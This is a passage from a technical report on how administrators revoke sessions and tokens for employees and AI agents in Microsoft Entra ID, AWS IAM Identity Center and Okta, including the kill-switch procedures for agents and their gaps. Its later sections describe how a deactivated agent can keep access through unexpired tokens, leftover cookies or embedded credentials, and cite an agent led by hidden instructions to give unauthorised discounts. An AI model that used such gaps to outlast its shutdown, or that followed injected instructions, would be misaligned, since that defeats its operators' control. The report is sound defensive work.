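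Krause and colleagues recommend that websites list the account's other sessions and tokens whenever someone changes a password, and offer to end them. They would let the user decide, whose preference may depend on whether the change is routine or meant to lock out someone who shares the account.

### What consumer services can't show about workplace software

A company can't use the 74.7% to estimate how many of its own applications would keep an intruder signed in. Ghasemisharif and colleagues distinguished website logins from enterprise logins and studied mainly website logins. Their sample consists of dating apps, news sites, shops and similar services that accept Facebook logins, while payroll systems and customer databases rarely accept them.

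The later samples have similar gaps. Krause and colleagues excluded websites that required a subscription or a signed contract, which is how companies usually buy software. Nam and Choi included Office 365 and Slack among their identity providers, but they tested changes an account's owner can make, not administrator tools.

Those tools could make a large difference, because an employer can ask whether a product supports single logout before buying it, and an administrator may be able to end an employee's sessions inside the product. Someone with a hijacked Facebook account has neither option. But a workplace application also sets its own cookie after login, and these studies don't show how often companies ask for logout support or whether it works when they get it. Institutions with their own administrators bought or built the Finnish university services that failed to achieve single logout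 in 2013.

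## Revoking a user in Microsoft Entra ID and AWS IAM Identity Center

In Microsoft Entra ID, which companies use to log their staff in to Microsoft 365 and other software, an administrator can disable an account and revoke its sessions. AWS IAM Identity Center, which gives staff one login for Amazon's cloud services, has similar controls. Both can stop new logins almost immediately, but the user's existing access can last from seconds to many hours, and in some applications neither provider limits how long it lasts.

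### Disabling an account in Entra ID

As of April 2026, Microsoft's guide to emergency revocation had three steps: disable the account, revoke its refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. A June 2026 revision explains how to do the first two in the admin centre, by clearing "Account enabled" and then selecting "Revoke sessions". EntraDiff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records this revision in *Users Revoke Access* (2026). The "Revoke sessions" button does the same as the command `Revoke-MgUserSignInSession`, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Rationalizes Session Revocation for User Accounts* (2026).

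Revoking sessions without disabling the account only forces a new login, so a thief who can pass the login checks can log in again. If the company copies its accounts from Active Directory, Microsoft's older directory for internal networks, the administrator should also disable the user there and reset the password twice. The second reset guards against an attack that uses a stolen hash of the password.

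After these steps, the user can't obtain new tokens for any application that relies on Entra. Okta's *Revoke User Sign In Sessions*, a guide for Okta customers who want to automate Microsoft's command, says the command also invalidates session cookies in the user's browser and may take a short time to work. These must be Entra's own cookies, because Microsoft says Entra can't directly revoke a session token issued by an application.

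Access tokens that Entra has already issued normally keep working until they expire. The US cybersecurity agency CISA states in *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) that defenders can't revoke these tokens and that the tokens last one hour by default. The German security company ERNW gives the usual range as 60 to 90 minutes in *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), so an administrator should plan for 90 minutes.

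Access is harder to revoke in an application that uses Entra only for login. Microsoft acknowledges that such an application may never send the user back to Entra while its own session token is valid. If a payroll application keeps its sessions for two weeks, an employee could keep access for two weeks after the administrator disabled the account.

Microsoft's main remedy is automatic provisioning, in which Entra creates and deactivates accounts inside other applications. It typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. When Entra notifies the payroll application that the employee's account is disabled, the application can end the employee's sessions, but only if somebody has configured it to. For applications without automatic provisioning, Microsoft suggests a manual process, such as opening a support ticket for the application's owner whenever somebody loses access.

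### The logout messages that Entra sends

Entra can send applications two kinds of logout message, and both travel through the user's browser.

Microsoft documents single logout by redirect for SAML applications, which reaches only those that have registered a logout address. Entra uses front-channel logout for OpenID Connect. The July 2026 description of its logout endpoint in EntraDiff's *OpenID Connect (OIDC) on the Microsoft identity platform* (2026) mentions no other method.

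Neither message helps an administrator who is revoking someone else's access. Faulkner (2023), in *Front-channel logout URL not being called*, reported that "revoke sessions", "sign out everywhere" and disabling the user all failed to make Entra call the application's logout address. A Microsoft employee replied that Entra sends the request when a user logs out through another application. This is one customer's test from three years ago, but the result fits how front-channel logout works.

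Back-channel logout would avoid this problem, but there is no sign that Entra supports it. Aaron B (2025), in *Entra Back-Channel logout support*, found no documentation of the feature and asked on Microsoft's forum how to force users out of internal applications when their accounts were disabled. Nobody answered, which is weak evidence that Entra lacks the feature, but it is consistent with the description of the logout endpoint.

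### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft has a faster mechanism, continuous access evaluation (CAE), for some of its own services. Entra notifies a service directly when something serious happens to a user's account, and the service stops accepting that user's tokens before they expire. CAE follows an OpenID standard for sharing security events. Microsoft made CAE generally available in January 2022.

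As of December 2025, Microsoft listed five events that trigger it:

- an administrator disables or deletes the account
- somebody changes or resets the password
- an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk

The third event covers only an older multifactor authentication setting that administrators turn on for one user at a time, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) points out in a review of ERNW's findings. Most companies are meant to require multifactor authentication through Conditional Access, Entra's system of access rules, and doing so doesn't trigger the event.

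For an employee reading e-mail in Outlook, a revocation goes like this:

1. Outlook gets an access token for Exchange, Microsoft's mail service, and tells Entra that it can handle an early rejection.
2. The administrator revokes the employee's sessions, and Entra sends the event to Exchange.
3. Outlook presents its token, which hasn't expired. Exchange finds the event and refuses the request with a "claim challenge", which tells Outlook to stop using its stored token.
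4. Outlook takes the challenge and its refresh token to Entra, which asks the employee to log in again. If the administrator has also disabled the account, the login fails.

Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to reach the service. ERNW measured shorter delays in September 2026. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused the token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had revoked the tokens. For Microsoft Graph, the API through which programs access much of Microsoft 365, the delay varied from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so these figures show typical behaviour and can't replace Microsoft's 15 minutes as the limit to plan for.

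CAE doesn't support guest accounts, which companies often give to contractors. It also may not immediately remove someone from a document that several people are editing together, so that person may have access until they close the document or the Office application.

Removing a user from a group takes effect much more slowly than revoking the user's sessions. Microsoft says that changes to group membership and access rules can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange, and advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions as well if the changes must apply immediately. After an administrator re-enables an account that was disabled by mistake, access typically takes 15 minutes to return in SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange.

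### Which services take part

CAE first covered Exchange, SharePoint and Teams, and Microsoft has gradually added other services. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, announced support in Azure DevOps, a service for software developers, in August 2025, and in November expected it to reach all customers by mid-December. Microsoft announced support in Power Platform, a set of tools for building business applications, on 3 August 2026.

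To test how far this expansion had gone, ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services and checked each one for a field that marks support for CAE. It could read the tokens for 740 services and found the field in 33 of them, or about 4.5%. The field was missing from the tokens for Azure Storage, the interface for managing Azure, and Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys.

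The 4.5% figure understates how common Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) is in daily use, because ERNW counted an obscure internal service the same as Exchange. But an administrator can't assume protection even at the 33 services that support CAE. Entra doesn't require a program to request a CAE token, and ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs regularly requested ordinary tokens for these services.

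Outside companies can write programs that handle a claim challenge, but ERNW found no public way for them to make their own services receive Entra's events, so the payroll application can't receive them. Microsoft offers an indirect route through Global Secure Access, a network service that can sit between users and applications.

Administrators can check Entra's login records to see which logins used a CAE token. Office 365 for IT Pros did this for its own small organisation and found only three applications that used one over 30 days. The records show who had this protection before an emergency, but they don't confirm that each service acted on the revocation, because customers can't see the messages between Entra and the services.

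### Why some tokens now last 28 hours

With CAE, an access token can last up to 28 hours instead of one. Microsoft had tried shortening token lifetimes to limit the damage from a stolen token, but found that this made its services less reliable without removing the risk. Once a service could refuse a token before it expired, Microsoft saw less need for a short lifetime. Longer-lived tokens also let people keep working during a brief Entra outage, since their programs don't need to contact Entra every hour.

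The argument depends on the service receiving the event. If it does, an administrator can stop a 28-hour token in minutes, rather than waiting an hour for an ordinary one to expire. If the event never arrives, or if what happened isn't one of the five events, the token can outlive an ordinary one by more than a day.

Only seven of the 33 services issued ERNW's researchers the longer-lived tokens. An administrator can bring the lifetime of these tokens back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency, which controls how often users must log in again. ERNW found that any value has this effect.

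### The Entra timeline

Suppose an administrator disables an employee's account and revokes its sessions at 10:00 on Monday. The employee obtained new tokens just before that.

| Latest time | What ends | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00, or shortly after | New logins and new tokens | Microsoft, April 2026 |
| 10:05 | Most access to Exchange, SharePoint and Teams with CAE tokens | ERNW, September 2026 |
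| 10:15 | The same access, by the provider's own upper figure | Microsoft, December 2025 |
| About 10:40 | Sessions in applications that act on Entra's provisioning updates | Microsoft, April 2026 |
| 11:00 to 11:30 | Ordinary access tokens | Microsoft, April 2026; ERNW, September 2026 |
| Tuesday 14:00 | A 28-hour token at a service that missed the event | Microsoft, December 2025 |
| No limit set by Entra | Sessions in applications that use Entra only for login | Microsoft, April 2026 |

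The last possible use is therefore in an application like payroll, and only payroll's own settings determine when it is.

### Disabling an AI agent in Entra

Microsoft also lets companies give an AI agent its own account, called an agent identity. According to Microsoft, such an agent can't use Entra's login pages, so it can't sign in to applications through OpenID Connect or SAML single sign-on. It has to call web APIs with tokens instead. This makes the agent easier to cut off than an employee, because it has no application cookies from federated logins that could outlive its account.

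An agent identity has no password or key. Each one is created from a template called a blueprint, which obtains tokens on the agent's behalf, according to Microsoft. An administrator can disable a single agent, or prevent every agent made from a blueprint from authenticating by disabling the blueprint's entry in the company's directory.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, as of September 2026, describes disabling as a way to stop an agent from receiving tokens while preserving its records for an investigation. According to EntraDiff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), an agent's sponsor, the person accountable for it, can also disable it but can't turn it back on. This is sensible in an emergency because the person who notices a problem can act immediately, and somebody else has to approve the agent's return.

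To stop all agents at once, an administrator can use Conditional Access rules, but one rule isn't enough. Microsoft provides separate rules for three cases:

- agents that use their own identities
- agents that work through a user account created for them
- agents that act on behalf of a person

Microsoft explains that in the third case the token preserves the person's identity, so a rule aimed only at agent identities can miss it. Microsoft advises first running the rules in a mode that only reports what they would block, then enforcing them. A company that creates the rules only during an emergency will have to skip that test or lose time on it.

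Microsoft doesn't state what happens to access tokens that a disabled agent already holds. The closest guidance is *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, which covers service principals, the accounts that programs use in Entra. Disabling a service principal triggers revocation, but only for requests to Microsoft Graph, and only if the program has opted in to continuous access evaluation. The guidance doesn't mention agent identities, although Entra's audit log records a new agent identity as an added service principal. Until Microsoft clarifies this, an administrator should assume that a disabled agent can use its last access token for up to 90 minutes.

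Administrators also have to find the agents. Some agents have no agent identity to disable because earlier versions of Microsoft's agent-building tools created ordinary service principals. An administrator can mark a service principal that someone may have misused as compromised, which triggers CAE where the token supports it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). An agent that works in an employee's browser has no account of its own. Its access depends on the employee's sessions, so it ends on the same timeline as the employee's access.

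### Three layers of session in AWS

In IAM Identity Center, an employee logs in to the access portal, a web page that lists the AWS accounts and applications the employee may use. Opening one starts another session. As of October 2026, AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center* gives the following limits, except the eight-hour default, which comes from AWS's *User interactive sessions*.

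| Session | How long it can last | After an administrator disables the user or deletes the session |
|---|---|---|
| Access portal | 8 hours by default, up to 90 days | Ends immediately |
| AWS's own applications | 1 hour, renewed automatically while the portal session lasts | Ends within about 30 minutes |
| Role credentials | Up to 12 hours | Continue until they expire |

In the second layer, regular check-ins can end a session without a logout message. An application such as Amazon Quick, a business analytics tool, has to renew its session with Identity Center. The first renewal attempt after the revocation fails, and the session ends.

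Role credentials are temporary keys that an employee receives when taking on a role, which is a set of permissions in an AWS account. AWS lets these keys work independently of the login so that a long-running job doesn't fail halfway through. They can be the most dangerous of the three because they may allow the holder to delete servers or copy databases. An AI agent that runs commands with an employee's role credentials can continue for up to 12 hours after an administrator has disabled the employee's user account.

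The table omits two kinds of session for which AWS gives no separate revocation time. Developers who use Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, can stay logged in for up to 90 days through an extended session that AWS describes as independent of the other sessions. Background sessions let machine-learning jobs run for hours or days after the user has left.

Identity Center also logs people in to other companies' SAML applications, but it doesn't send them single logout requests. If the payroll application accepts logins from Identity Center, the administrator has no more control over its session than with Entra.

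### Blocking role credentials that already exist

AWS's usual method for revoking role sessions isn't available for the roles that Identity Center creates from permission sets, its templates for access. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that administrators can't edit these roles. The method would also interrupt every colleague using the same role, because it denies access to everyone who assumed the role before a certain time.

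The administrator has to block the person instead. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends preparing a rule in advance with a placeholder where the user's identifier will go. The central part looks like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "identitystore:userId": "user-to-block" }
  }
}
```

The company attaches this rule to its AWS accounts through a service control policy, which limits what anyone in those accounts can do. In an emergency, the administrator replaces the placeholder with the employee's identifier. AWS then refuses the employee's requests in all of those accounts, even if the employee switches roles, while other people can keep working.

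The keys remain valid, so a thief can use them again if the administrator removes the rule after an hour. AWS advises leaving the rule in place for at least 12 hours. The company can put the same denial in the permission sets instead of a service control policy.

### The order of the steps

The order of the steps matters. In AWS's *Revoke user access*, as of September 2026, the administrator first applies the deny rule and then removes the user's access to roles. If the company uses an outside identity provider, the administrator next disables the user there. After that, the administrator deletes the portal session and disables the user in Identity Center.

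An administrator who disables the user before deleting the session can no longer delete it from the console. The administrator can fix this by re-enabling the user, deleting the session and then disabling the user again.

AWS's documents also conflict on what disabling a user does. The overview of sessions says that a disabled user loses the access portal immediately and can't start a new role session. The revocation procedure warns that a disabled user with an open portal session can continue to take on new roles until the administrator removes their access. The warning is safer to follow. If it is correct, the 12 hours start when the user can no longer take on a role, which may be well after the administrator disabled the account.

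Suppose the employee assumed a role at 9:59 for a session of 12 hours, the maximum. At 10:00, the administrator deletes the employee's portal session, removes their access to roles and disables their user account.

| Latest time | What ends | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Portal access and new sessions | AWS, October 2026 |
| About 10:30 | Sessions in AWS's own applications | AWS, October 2026 |
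| 21:59 without the deny rule | Role credentials | AWS, October 2026 |
| When the deny rule takes effect | Use of role credentials in the accounts it covers | AWS, September 2026 |
| No limit set by Identity Center | Sessions in other companies' SAML applications | AWS, October 2026 |

### When Entra controls the login to AWS

At many companies, employees log in to the AWS portal through Entra. The delays in revoking access can then add up. Identity Center doesn't accept SAML single logout from an outside identity provider, so ending the Entra session leaves the AWS portal session open.

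Suppose the employee logs in to AWS through Entra at 9:59, with the default eight-hour portal session, and an administrator disables the account at 10:00, but only in Entra. If AWS isn't notified, the employee can use the portal until 17:59. A role session started just before then could last until 5:59 the next morning, almost 20 hours after the revocation. With a 90-day portal session, the employee could assume new roles for three months.

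Automatic provisioning can shorten the time the employee keeps access by also disabling the user in Identity Center, typically within 40 minutes. AWS warns, however, that the employee may still be able to assume new roles from an open portal session after that. The administrator needs to remove the employee's access and delete the session in AWS, and apply the deny rule to any role credentials already in use.

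## Okta's Universal Logout and its off switch for AI agents

Neither Entra nor AWS can end a session in a payroll application that another company runs. Okta, which sells login services to companies, has a feature for this called Universal Logout. When an administrator or a security rule triggers it, Okta ends the employee's Okta session and then asks each application that supports the feature to end its own.

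Okta also sells Okta for AI Agents, a product for registering agents and controlling what they can reach. In March 2026 Okta announced that it could revoke all of an agent's access tokens instantly. The procedure it documented by June stopped an agent from getting new tokens, but tokens it already held kept working until they expired or somebody revoked them separately. By December, Okta could also block those tokens immediately, but only for agents whose requests pass through Okta's gateway.

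### From the administrator's click to the application

Suppose somebody has stolen an employee's account. With Universal Logout, the response goes like this:

1. The administrator opens the employee's profile in Okta, selects "Clear user sessions" and ticks a box to include "Logout enabled apps and Okta API tokens".
2. Okta ends the employee's sessions at Okta and revokes the tokens it has issued to the employee.
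3. Okta calls the server of each application that supports Universal Logout and that the company has set up for it.
4. Each application ends the employee's sessions and asks for a new login on the next visit.

According to Okta's *Configure Universal Logout*, an administrator who leaves the tick box empty still ends the employee's Okta sessions and revokes the tokens, but doesn't invoke Universal Logout. The employee's open sessions in other applications can then continue. Okta's *Introducing Universal Logout for all Adaptive MFA customers* (2025) presents this gap as the reason for the feature.

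Ending Okta's own session prevents silent re-login. But, as in Entra, the administrator must also disable the account to keep out a thief who can pass the login checks.

A security rule can also start the process if the company has Identity Threat Protection, an Okta product that watches for changes in risk. The trigger determines how much Okta clears, as Okta's *Universal Logout revocations* explains:

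| Trigger | Okta cookies and tokens that Okta clears |
|---|---|
| An administrator clears the user's sessions | The user's, on all devices |
| The user's risk level breaks a rule | The user's |
| A session breaks the company's general session rules | Only those on the device where it happened, if the user is signed in on several |
| A login to one application breaks that application's rules | Only those for that application |

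Companies that have Okta's Adaptive MFA package without Identity Threat Protection can start Universal Logout only by hand. When Okta extended the feature to them in August 2025, it limited them to three users a minute. That limit hardly matters for one stolen account, but an administrator would need at least three hours and 20 minutes to log out 600 of them.

### Calling the application

For applications in its catalogue, Okta uses whatever interface the vendor already offers for ending sessions. Okta's *Configure Universal Logout for supported apps* instructs a company's administrator to enter admin credentials for each application so that Okta can call that interface. Until somebody does this, Okta can't end the application's sessions, even if the application supports Universal Logout.

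The effects of a Universal Logout call also vary by application. A call to Google Workspace also signs the user out of Google Cloud, because the two share an identity system. Surf suspends the user until an administrator restores access through Surf. Axonius, a security company, keeps the account active but ends all the user's open sessions and revokes their API tokens. According to Axonius' *Configuring Okta Universal Logout*, its software also logs the time, the user's email address and the result of every request, which an administrator can check later.

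A company can also connect its own SAML and OpenID Connect applications, but these have to support a proposed standard called Global Token Revocation.

### The Global Token Revocation request

Aaron Parecki, who works at Okta, wrote the proposal. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, defines a single request that an identity provider or a security tool can send to an application's authorization server, the component that issues the application's tokens. For the payroll application, it could look like this:

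```http
POST /global-token-revocation
Host: payroll.example.net
Content-Type: application/json
Authorization: Bearer SIGNED-TOKEN

{
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "https://login.example.com",
    "sub": "248289761001"
  }
}
```

The `sub_id` field here identifies the user by the identity provider and its identifier for the account. It could instead use an e-mail address or the application's own user number. Unlike a logout token in back-channel logout, the request has no field for a session ID. If an AI agent works under an employee's account, an administrator can't use this request to stop the agent without also logging out the employee.

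The signed token in the `Authorization` line proves who sent the request. Parecki recommends that the token expire after five minutes and that the identity provider sign it with the key it already uses for logins, so that payroll can check the signature without any new setup. The token also has to contain the exact address of payroll's endpoint, which stops a dishonest application from reusing a token it receives in a revocation request to log people out somewhere else.

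Once payroll has checked the request, it has three duties:

- It must revoke all the user's refresh tokens.
- It should invalidate the user's access tokens.
- It must make the user log in again before it issues new tokens.

Unlike back-channel logout, Parecki's draft makes no exception for refresh tokens with offline access. If the employee had approved an unattended agent in the payroll application, the agent would lose its refresh token, as would anyone else using the account.

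Revoking access tokens is optional because some applications can't do it. If a token is only a reference to a record on the authorization server, the server can revoke it by deleting the record. A self-contained token contains its permissions and a signature, so an API can accept it without contacting the authorization server. To revoke such a token before it expires, the application needs another mechanism, such as a published list of token statuses that every API checks.

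None of the three duties mentions browser sessions. Parecki clearly expects those sessions to end, since the draft's security discussion assumes that the user will be logged out of all devices, but developers have to work out how to end them.

### What a successful reply means

Payroll answers with HTTP 204 if it has accepted the request and started revocation. It can return 404 if it doesn't know the user, or 422 if it can't log the user out. Parecki states that 204 doesn't guarantee that every token has stopped working, and that an application may send it without revoking any access tokens. An application can report completion later through the Shared Signals framework, but Parecki doesn't require it.

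An Okta tutorial (2024, updated July 2026) unintentionally shows that a 204 response doesn't prove a user has been logged out. The tutorial takes developers through building the endpoint for a small to-do application. The first version returns 204 if it finds the user's email address in the database, but it doesn't end any sessions yet. An identity provider that called this endpoint would receive a success code while the user went on working.

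The tutorial's finished version searches the application's session store for the user's sessions and deletes them. The user can still see the page that was open, but the server refuses the next attempt to add a task. The developer has to add code that sends the browser back to the login page. The tutorial keeps its sessions in the memory of one server, so an application that runs on several servers would need a shared store, as it does for back-channel logout.

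At the end of the tutorial, the developer tests the logout with a trial account. Okta's console shows "Sessions cleared and tokens revoked", but only the trial user's failed attempt to add another task confirms the logout.

Developers who build on Auth0, which Okta owns, don't need to write the endpoint because Auth0's *Universal Logout* provides one for applications whose users log in through Okta, SAML or OpenID Connect. The application may still need back-channel logout to end its own sessions. In that case, Okta calls Auth0, and Auth0 sends the application a logout token. If either message fails, the application's session stays active.

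### An expired draft

Global Token Revocation is an individual draft by Parecki, not a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the main internet standards, lists it as having no IETF endorsement or formal standing. Parecki had published an early version by November 2023, and the latest version, from February 2026, expired on 28 August 2026.

Okta's setup instructions require custom applications to support the draft even though it has expired. Expired drafts are often followed by a new version, and existing endpoints still work. But a developer who builds an endpoint now can't be sure that the final rules will be the same, or that other identity providers will ever send requests to it.

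### Sixteen entries in a catalogue of 8,000

As of July 2026, Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* had 16 entries with full support:

- Box, Cerby, Dropbox for Business, and Google Workspace with Google Cloud
- Island.io, Linear, PagerDuty and Salesforce
- Salto, Sastrify, Slack and Splunk
- Surf, Zendesk, Zerocater and Zoom

Another 11 entries had partial support. Okta's catalogue of ready-made connections is far larger. Okta put it at more than 8,200 in March (Okta, 2026) and more than 8,000 in September (Okta, 2026).

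The 16 listed applications are about 0.2% of the 8,200 connections in the catalogue, but this share doesn't measure how often Universal Logout fails. The catalogue includes connections for other purposes, such as reviewing access, managing administrator accounts and importing AI agents, and many of these may have no user session to end. The list omits custom applications that companies connect through Global Token Revocation. It may also be incomplete, since Axonius documents its support for Universal Logout but isn't on it.

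The 16 entries also include some of the most widely used workplace software. Universal Logout could cover most staff sessions at a company that works mainly in Google Workspace, Slack, Salesforce and Zoom, but a company that depends on specialised payroll and accounting software might find none of it on the list.

"Full support" also has conditions. Slack's entry covers only its Enterprise product. Universal Logout doesn't work for custom SAML and OpenID Connect applications if the company has turned on Federation Broker Mode, and Okta tells administrators to assign users to the application explicitly instead. A company would learn more from counting its own applications and testing each one than from either of Okta's figures.

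Universal Logout also has gaps in Okta's own products. According to Okta's *Universal Logout supported apps and devices*, the feature covers the admin console and the page where employees open their applications, but not Okta Privileged Access, which controls access to servers and other sensitive systems. Okta can also sign a user out of a company computer, but the computer checks for the command only every 15 minutes, and only while it is connected to Okta.

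### Partial logout from Microsoft 365

Microsoft's is the most important entry under partial support. It covers Microsoft 365, the Azure portal, Dynamics 365, Power BI and several security products, which share one identity system. Universal Logout revokes only the refresh tokens for these products. The user's sessions last until the existing access tokens expire or the user signs out, and how long that takes varies by product.

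Suppose the employee logs in to Microsoft 365 through Okta and an administrator triggers Universal Logout at 10:00. Slack Enterprise could end its session immediately. The employee might still be able to read e-mail in Outlook until the access token expires, which could be after 11:00 for an ordinary Entra token. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation might end this access sooner, but it isn't on Okta's list, so an administrator would need to test it before relying on it.

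For the other ten partial entries, Okta links to the vendors' instructions but doesn't explain which part of the logout is missing, so an administrator has to look up each one before an emergency.

### The tokens that Universal Logout leaves alone

Okta's revocation table has two rows for credentials that Okta issues on a user's behalf for use in other systems: API tokens and custom authorization servers. Okta clears API tokens after two of the four triggers, one of which is an administrator's manual action. The table shows nothing cleared for custom authorization servers under any trigger.

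A company sets up a custom authorization server in Okta to issue access tokens for its own APIs. An employee might use a reporting program that reads payroll data with a token from such a server. According to the table, the program could keep using that token even after an administrator cleared all the employee's sessions.

AI agents use this kind of token. Okta's *AI agents* describes an arrangement in which an agent first obtains a short statement from Okta about itself and the user it is working for. The agent can then exchange that statement at a custom authorization server for an access token to a company API. Logging out the employee therefore isn't a dependable way to stop the employee's agent, and Okta has a separate procedure for that.

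### The off switch in the announcement and in the manual

Okta announced Okta for AI Agents on 16 March 2026 and released it on 30 April. Okta said in the announcement that a feature called Universal Logout for AI Agents could "instantly revoke all access tokens" and end an agent's access throughout a company's systems if the agent strayed from its task or opened sensitive data unexpectedly. In a note at the end, Okta warned customers that features not yet available might arrive late or never.

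Okta's support article *Understanding the Okta for AI Agents Kill Switch*, as of June 2026, describes something more modest. There is no automated kill switch, and suspicious behaviour by an agent doesn't trigger anything. An administrator has to do three things by hand:

1. Deactivate the agent's record in Okta.
2. Deactivate the application linked to the agent.
3. Deactivate the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens.

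The agent then can't get new tokens. The ones it already has remain valid until they expire, unless an administrator explicitly revokes them.

An administrator who follows the three steps and then revokes every token has done roughly what the announcement promised. But the announcement presented this as something Okta would do instantly, and in June it took a person at least four actions. If the agent's tokens are self-contained, revoking them may also have no effect at an API that never checks for revocation.

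Okta's other documents from 2026 differ in the same way. In its blog post for the April release, Okta promised an "instant kill switch" and containment "across every system". In the product datasheet dated the same month, Okta (2026) also called deactivation instant, but said only that it would prevent new token requests and future authorizations, which matches the support article. By July, in *Give every AI agent an identity*, Okta was offering to "rapidly revoke access".

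The delay depends on how long the agent's tokens last. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm about a payroll agent at 10:00, the agent renews its access token at 10:05, and the administrator completes the three steps at 10:06. The agent can keep reading payroll data until 11:05 if its tokens last an hour, or until 10:10 if they last five minutes.

As of June 2026, the shortest token lifetime Okta allowed was five minutes, for agents and everyone else, although the company planned to reduce that minimum. The lifetime is set for a whole authorization server, so shortening it for one risky agent makes every other program that uses the server renew its tokens more often.

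The third step has a similar side effect, because deactivating an authorization server stops every agent that uses it from getting new tokens. Since October 2026, a single custom authorization server has been able to serve many tool servers, which saves administrators work but could make this step more disruptive. A company that wants to stop one agent without stopping others should find out in advance which agents share an authorization server.

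Okta's developer documentation describes a deactivated agent as unable to authenticate or connect to resources, which suggests that the first step might be enough. However, the procedure in the support article includes all three steps. As with AWS's conflicting instructions, following the longer procedure is safer.

Okta recommended that companies needing a faster response set up alerts in their security monitoring and write down the manual procedure beforehand. It said it planned to add automatic triggers. Okta's *Product Innovation*, the company's log of new releases, had no entry for them up to 13 November 2026. Okta may have released something without listing it there, but it would be strange to leave such an important feature out of a log that includes new fields for agent profiles.

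### Agent Gateway

The main change since June is Okta's Agent Gateway, which became generally available on 8 October 2026. It is a server between an AI agent and the tools the agent uses. The agent connects to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI agents access to tools and data.

A request through the gateway goes like this:

1. The agent asks the gateway to use a tool, for example to look up an employee's salary in the payroll system.
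2. The gateway checks the agent's identity, the user it is working for and the company's rules for that agent.
3. If the rules allow the request, the gateway uses a short-lived credential to call the payroll system. The agent never receives this credential.
4. The gateway logs the request and returns the result.

Okta had previously controlled mainly who could log in and which tokens they received. Its president of products and technology, Ric Smith, called the move into the path of each request "a very different transition for Okta" (Anthony, 2026, *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*).

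Okta's *Okta for AI Agents status types*, as of 5 December 2026, states that deactivating an agent also blocks its requests with unexpired access tokens if the agent is routed through the gateway. The payroll system doesn't have to take part, because the gateway stops the request before it gets there. After an administrator reactivates the agent, it must authenticate again to get a new token.

The table puts Okta's descriptions in order.

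| Date | Where Okta describes it | What happens to access tokens the agent already has |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Announcement | Okta can revoke all of them instantly |
| April 2026 | Datasheet | Not mentioned; the agent can't request new ones |
| June 2026 | Support article | They work until expiry, unless an administrator revokes them |
| December 2026 | Status guide | The gateway refuses them, if the agent uses the gateway |

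For agents behind the gateway, Okta has delivered much of what it announced in March, though a person still has to decide to deactivate the agent. Okta doesn't state how many seconds the block takes to take effect.

The gateway can only block requests that pass through it. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* gives the example of a developer who pastes personal access tokens for GitHub and Slack into an agent's configuration so that the agent can use both. If the company later connects the agent to the gateway but leaves those tokens in the configuration, the agent can still use them after an administrator deactivates the agent. An agent that works in a browser with an application's cookie can likewise keep using the cookie after it is deactivated.

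Deactivating or deleting an agent in Okta doesn't remove it from the platform it was built on. An agent made in Salesforce's Agentforce, for example, still exists there and can use any access Salesforce itself has given it.

In the summer of 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from one such connection to break into hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. The long-lived tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's sales chat tool. Okta's chief product officer, Ely Kahn, argued in an interview with SC Media that the gateway's short-lived tokens reduce this danger. That is true if the company also finds and revokes the long-lived tokens.

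Finding AI agents is a separate task, and several of Okta's releases since Oktane are meant to help with it. In November the company added a connection to CrowdStrike's security software, which looks for AI agents on employees' computers and reports what they connect to. According to *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security* (Anthony, 2026), CrowdStrike and AWS also belong to the Blueprint Alliance, which Okta presented at Oktane as a way to combine identity information with controls from several vendors.

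### Pausing an agent or cutting it off

A faster switch also makes it easier to stop an agent by mistake. Bhakti Pitre of ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, argued at Oktane that a kill switch is "not just a button". In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026), Pitre says that an agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause while somebody investigates. But an agent that was allowed to give customers a 10% discount, and now gives 100% because somebody has slipped it hidden instructions, needs to lose its access at once.

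Pitre argued that an administrator should know which business processes depend on an agent before shutting it off. If a payroll agent stops halfway through a monthly run, some employees may be paid and others not. ServiceNow can map these dependencies and can reduce an agent's permissions without removing all of them.

ServiceNow has a commercial interest in this view, since the map is part of what it sells. It also sells its own kill switch, which can shut down an agent in real time when it exceeds its permissions, according to Techzine's *ServiceNow moves beyond Control Tower to govern and kill enterprise AI*. But the argument is sound for the many cases in which an agent is merely broken. It also helps explain why a company might not want an automatic trigger that acts on every unusual request. Okta plans to add rules to its gateway in 2027 that are based partly on an agent's purpose,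 but Smith said that making them strict without blocking legitimate work is an unsolved research problem.

In the discount case, every sale made while an administrator investigates before shutting down the agent loses money. An administrator who can't tell the two cases apart could deactivate the agent at the gateway first and investigate afterwards. Deactivation leaves the agent's owner, credentials and settings in place, so if the alarm is false, somebody can reactivate the agent and let it authenticate again. Somebody would still need to check any interrupted task by hand.

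## Shared Signals and IPSIE: telling applications when a session must end

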